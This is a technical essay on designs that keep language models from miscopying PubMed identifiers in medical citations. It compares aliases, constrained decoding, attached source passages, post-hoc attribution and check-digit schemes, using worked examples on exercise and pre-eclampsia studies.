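A claim can pass all these checks and still be a poor basis for advice. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. An answer that accurately reports the lower risk in the New Haven study has a real source that supports it, but the result could be due to chance, which a doctor has to weigh before advising a patient.

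## Designs in which the model does not write the identifier

The software has the correct PMIDs before the model starts writing, so it can print them itself instead of checking the model's copies afterwards. In one design, the model writes a short label and the software replaces it with a PMID. Other designs limit which digits the model can write, attach a passage from the stored source, or find sources for the answer after it is written.

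### Aliases

An alias is a short label, such as [3], that stands for a retrieved article. The software numbers the ten articles, keeps a table matching each number to its PMID, and leaves the PMIDs out of the model's input. Suppose the Danish study of exercise and pre-eclampsia is [3]. When the model writes that Danish women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week had a higher risk of severe pre-eclampsia [3], the software looks up 3 in the table and prints 19055653. The model can't miscopy a PMID that was never in its input. Bašaragin and colleagues proposed the numerals 1 to 10 for this reason.

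OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends aliases such as "turn0file1", in which "turn0" refers to the first search and "file1" to the second document it returned. The model puts the alias between special marker characters, and the developer's software turns it into a link. OpenAI trains its models on similar markers, and according to the guide, unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors, especially when the task is hard or the model has little room to reason.

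A model can write even a familiar marker incorrectly. On OpenAI's forum, a developer called dragonek reported garbled citations from GPT-5.4 mini, which another user traced to the model repeating the citation inside the marker instead of closing it. The sample code in OpenAI's guide ignores a marker whose alias contains unexpected characters, so the claim loses its citation. The code also accepts any alias in the right format, such as "turn0file12" when a search returned only ten documents, so the developer still has to compare each alias with the table.

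Plain numerals have a further drawback in medicine, where a model may confuse them with the many numbers in abstracts. Dexter's *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in software that categorizes invoices. The company found that its models confused numeric aliases with amounts and quantities, so it switched to random six-character aliases such as "a7x2k9".

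### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets the model write PMIDs but blocks any digit that can't lead to a retrieved one. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *From Matching to Generation*, describe the usual method. The software arranges the valid identifiers in a prefix tree, where identifiers that begin alike share a branch until they diverge. Here is the tree for the six articles that GPT-4 Turbo cited on exercise and pre-eclampsia:

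```
1 - 5 - 466498          New Haven study
  - 9 - 0 - 55653       Danish study
      - 9 - 16877       Amsterdam study
2 - 0 - 121498
  - 3 - 836014
  - 5 - 92903
```

After each digit, the software finds the tokens that continue a branch, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. When the model starts a PMID, it can write only 1 or 2. After "190", each remaining digit is fixed. The software allows the closing bracket only at the end of a branch. Suppose the model has written "1905565" and gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 3 a probability of 0.4. Without the constraint, it would tend to write 4 and produce a near miss. The constraint rules out 4, so the model writes 3, which is correct.

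Errors in the early digits are more dangerous. Suppose the model is citing the Danish study but writes 9 instead of 0 after "19". Without the constraint, it might write the remaining digits correctly and produce 19955653. A membership check would catch that number because it is not in the retrieved set, and software could repair it because it is one digit from the Danish PMID but five from the Amsterdam one. With the constraint, the model can only continue to 19916877, the Amsterdam study, so the error becomes a swapped identifier.

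This can happen only where the tree branches. The tree allows three of the 72 possible single-digit errors in the Danish PMID, all in the first three digits, and corrects any error in the last five.

Two recent papers differ on whether such constraints help in general. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that they usually improve answers by moving probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. At each step, the software divides the probability of each allowed token by the total for all allowed tokens. Because that total is at most 1, no valid PMID becomes less likely, whether it belongs to the right article or the wrong one. If a model writes the right PMID 97% of the time, a swapped one 1% of the time and a near miss 2% of the time, the constraint removes the near misses, and the rate of swapped identifiers is then between 1% and 3%.

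Reddy, Walker and colleagues warn in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that when the valid options had little probability to begin with, the constraint can push the model towards output that is valid at each step but wrong in meaning. In their remedy, the model first writes a draft, and the software then applies the constraint to a second version based on that draft.

The extra computation is modest. *GRAFT* (2026), which uses a prefix tree to retrieve scientific papers, found that looking up branches took negligible time compared with running the model, although the software had to mask a list of 128,256 possible tokens at every step. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that simple implementations cause severe delays on the specialised chips that run large models, but its trees hold whole catalogues of items rather than ten PMIDs.

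A developer can also combine constraints with aliases. The free Python package citeformer does this by allowing only citation markers that refer to a supplied source. For models on the developer's own machine, it directly blocks tokens that would form any other marker. For OpenAI's models, it requests an answer in a fixed structure, where each sentence comes with a list of numbers between 1 and the number of sources. It then turns these lists into markers such as [3]. In one test, the prompt demanded citations to [7] and [8] when there were only six sources. The model always complied without citeformer and never did with it. The constraint guarantees that result, which doesn't show whether the model cited the right one of the six.

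*Sentence-grounded citations beat prompted citations on ALCE* uses a more useful measure and tests it on the general-knowledge questions that Gao and colleagues assembled for their citation scores. Answers generated sentence by sentence in a fixed structure scored 4 to 7 F1 points higher on citations than answers from a model that was only told to cite. Two language models judged the results. The fixed structure changed how the model organised its answer as well as which labels it could write, so the constraint on labels may not explain the whole improvement.

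### Source passages attached by software

A citation can also quote the passage it relies on. In the version OpenAI's guide describes, the software numbers the lines of each source, and the model adds a line range to the alias. For the New Haven result, the model might cite line 5 of source 7. The software fetches that line from its stored copy of the abstract and prints it under the claim with the PMID, so the model can't misquote it.

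The model can still choose the wrong line. OpenAI warns that line ranges are harder for models than larger blocks of text and recommends blocks for most systems. A short abstract could be a single block, but the reader would then have to find the relevant sentence.

Some companies' services provide the links. Parallel's *Citations* describes answers that come with a separate list of web sources, each with its title, its address, and the start and end of the text it supports. This could link each half of a sentence comparing two trials to its own trial, which a pair of PMIDs at the end of the sentence does not do. Anthropic's Citations API also provides links, and citeformer supports it without adding any constraint of its own, so the guarantee that a citation points to a supplied source comes from Anthropic's system.

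A printed passage also makes a wrong alias easier to notice. If a claim about adults with migraine appears above a passage about adolescents, the doctor can see the mismatch without opening PubMed.

### Attribution after generation

In this design, the model writes its answer without any citations. The software splits the answer into sentences, compares each one with all ten abstracts, and attaches the PMID of the best match. A sentence without a close enough match stays uncited. The true sentence about Danish women and severe pre-eclampsia would closely match the Danish abstract, so the software would attach PMID 19055653.

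A matching step that relies on shared words can also attach a valid PMID to a false claim that blends separate details, such as the claim that women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week had a lower risk. Using a verifier to choose the source is safer, but it has to compare every sentence with ten abstracts, and each comparison could lead it to accept the wrong one.

The attached source may not be the one the model used, which also makes it harder for a developer to find the cause of an error.

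*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* provides some evidence for separating writing from referencing, though for bibliographic details rather than medical claims. Models with web search first wrote references, of which 50.9% were fully correct. A program then fetched the official record for each paper, and the models revised their references to match it, which raised the share to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into 0.8% of what had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and used the program in a single stage. But the program needs an identifier or a title to start from, so if the model picks the wrong paper, the program will fetch that paper's record.

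### Are short labels more reliable?

Most of the evidence comes from UUIDs, the 36-character codes that databases use to label records. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale had Claude models group a list of items by identifier and compared UUIDs with integers. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on finding passages and answering questions, with documents labeled with either sequential numbers or random alphanumeric strings.

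| Test | Long or random labels | Short or sequential labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 200 items with 100 identifiers | 48.5 errors on average | 6 errors |
| Claude Haiku, 100 items with 50 identifiers | 2 to 4 errors | 2 to 4 errors |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, average score on 11 tasks | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The large gap in the first row is less reliable than it seems. Hale ran each version twice, and the UUID version made 29 errors in one run and 68 in the other. The totals also include wrong item counts, which are not identifier errors. When the list was half as long, the gap disappeared. A medical answer with ten articles is a much smaller task than either list, and a PMID takes three to eight tokens, compared with the 24 Hale counted for a UUID.

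Gemini's average fell by only 0.03 with random labels, and its score on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, rose from 0.88 to 0.90. The label's position had a larger effect. The team normally printed the label before and after each document, and dropping the second copy lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.59. A developer can therefore print each alias or PMID before and after its abstract, whatever format the system uses.

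Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* also reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval, but it gives no figures. Smaller models may be more sensitive to such choices. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) varied the position of the correct entry in long inputs and found that the accuracy of three small models depended heavily on whether the text used UUIDs or plain words.

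None of these tests compared PMIDs with aliases on medical citations, but they suggest that aliases probably reduce copying errors in weak models and long lists. A strong model given ten abstracts may make almost no copying errors even without aliases, since tuned Mistral v0.2, a small model from 2023, already had an error rate of only 0.08%.

### Errors that nobody sees

The drawback of short labels is that a wrong one usually still matches a retrieved article. If the model writes another digit in place of the 3 in [3], eight of the nine possible labels belong to other retrieved articles and only [0] does not. If the numbering starts at zero, as in Anthropic's example, all nine do. A random slip in a PMID almost never produces another retrieved article's number. A membership check therefore catches nearly every wrong PMID but misses most wrong labels, although the model may make more errors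 when it writes long identifiers.

How much this matters depends on the type of error. A model can choose the right article and miscopy its PMID, or it can choose the wrong article. Aliases largely eliminate miscopying because there is almost nothing to copy. They don't prevent the model from choosing the wrong article, but PMIDs don't reliably reveal that error either, since the model may copy the wrong article's PMID perfectly. Aliases therefore hide a wrong choice only when the model would also have garbled the PMID.

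The Mistral counts give a rough upper limit for these cases. If every near miss had become a wrong alias, about 87 in 4,000 of tuned v0.1's citations would have been silently wrong for this reason, and about three of tuned v0.2's. If most of the near misses were simple copying errors, the numbers would be far lower. Measuring the actual rate would require running the same model on the same questions with both formats, and having experts identify the article each sentence describes. The experts would need to check about 2,300 citations in each format to distinguish reliably between silent error rates of 1% and 2%, and about 23,500 to distinguish between 0.1% and 0.2%.

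A support check can catch some of the errors that a membership check misses, but wrong aliases are harder for it to catch. A near-miss PMID usually leads to an article on an unrelated topic, such as dental implants, which any verifier should reject. A wrong alias leads to another article on the same question, often with the same drug, disease and outcome. In the 2025 BioGen track, Llama 3.3 must have accepted at least seven in ten of the citations that the experts rejected. The lost warning matters with a checker that lenient, but much less with a careful one or a doctor who reads the cited passage.

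### Getting the warning back

Check digits solve a similar problem for book numbers. A 13-digit ISBN passes the check if its digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, add up to a multiple of ten. For 9780306406157, the total is 100. Changing one digit changes the total by between 1 and 9, or by three times as much. None of those amounts is a multiple of ten, so the check catches any single-digit error. ORCID iDs, which identify researchers, also end in a check character.

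The software can use the same rule to check an alias. Article 3 becomes [39], because 3 × 1 + 9 × 3 = 30, and article 2 becomes [26], because 2 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 20. If the model writes [36], the total is 21, which isn't a multiple of 10, so the software reports an error. It can't correct the citation, though, because [36] is one digit away from both aliases.

Repair requires aliases that differ from one another in at least three characters, for the same reason as with digit distance between PMIDs. In this set, every pair differs in all three:

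| Alias | Article | Characters that differ from "B2K" |
|---|---|---|
| B7K | Danish study | 1 |
| F2R | New Haven study | 2 |
| M9T | Amsterdam study | 3 |
| W4H | Systematic review | 3 |

If the model writes B2K instead of B7K, the software finds that no article has that alias and corrects it to B7K, the closest match. The software can still detect an error in two characters, but it may then pick the wrong article. For example, if the model writes F2K instead of B7K, the alias is closer to F2R than to B7K.

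This protection works only if the model gets part of the alias wrong. A model that has chosen the wrong article will write that article's alias, F2R, in full, and no spacing between aliases can expose the error. A model that copies by context may do the same after getting only the first letter wrong, because "F" leads to "2R". If the whole alias is one token, as 39 is for models that group digits, a slip is likely to replace it with another complete alias. Single-token labels are easy to copy because they have no parts to get wrong, but this also makes their errors hard to detect.

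Developers have built parts of such a system. The software library unigram turns identifiers into common English words, so that "a14ed61a" becomes "password email share building". Any two words on its list differ by more than one character, and an optional extra word acts as a check digit. The library's tests confirm that the extra word catches every replacement of a single word, but its documentation reports no test of how accurately models cite with it. Dexter's random six-character aliases also usually differ enough from one another, though only by chance. With the company's method, only about one in 2,000 sets of ten aliases would contain two that differ in fewer than three characters. Dexter reports no error rates either, so using spaced aliases to expose citation errors in medical answers is still a proposal.

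The software can also record how uncertain the model was. With constrained decoding, it can log how much probability it removed. In the example where the model preferred 4 to 3, it removed 0.6, which is a clear warning even though the printed PMID is correct. With aliases, it can log a near-tie between [3] and [7]. Zhang and colleagues found that copying errors clustered at near-ties, so it is plausible that these logs would help identify wrong citations, but they tested security keys, not citations. Logging uncertainty also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

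### The case for leaving PMIDs in the output

The simplest argument for PMIDs is that they need no table to map aliases to articles. A mistake in that table can corrupt every citation at once. If one part of the software counts articles from zero and another from one, each citation points to the article next to the intended one, even though every alias is still valid.

Follow-up questions can cause a similar fault. Suppose [3] is the Danish study in the first answer, and the software numbers a new set of articles from 1 for the second question. The first answer is still in the model's input, so the model may repeat a sentence about Danish women with its old [3], which now refers to a different article. Dexter makes a new table for each request, which is fine for sorting invoices but risky in a conversation. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping the same label for a source, and the aliases it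 uses include the search number. If the first set had ten articles, a medical system could number the next set from 11.

PMIDs also make logs easier to read. An engineer investigating a complaint months later can look up 19055653 in PubMed, but can't interpret [3] without the table from that day. Storing the table with the answer, or logging the text before and after the replacement, would solve this. Dexter's whole replacement program is only about 30 lines long, so neither having readable logs nor avoiding the table saves much work.

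A better argument is that a miscopied PMID may reveal that the model has lost track of its source, but this warning becomes rarer as models improve. Suppose that 50 answers in 1,000 contain a blended claim. Tuned v0.2 would print about three wrong PMIDs in those answers, so even if each were in a different blended answer, 47 of the 50 would have no warning. Tuned v0.1 would give many more warnings, but a developer who could choose v0.2 would be unlikely to keep the worse model for that reason.

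A record check can also warn of a mismatch in either format. ai4curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* recommends requiring the article's title with each PMID, and an alias could likewise be paired with an author's name, such as [3, Østerdal]. If the model writes [7, Østerdal], the check will show that the name doesn't match article 7, the New Haven study. The name may also help the model choose the right article. *PDMR* (2026) found that labels based on titles gave models useful cues that random numbers did not, though its models had to recall the labels from training rather than copy them from the input.
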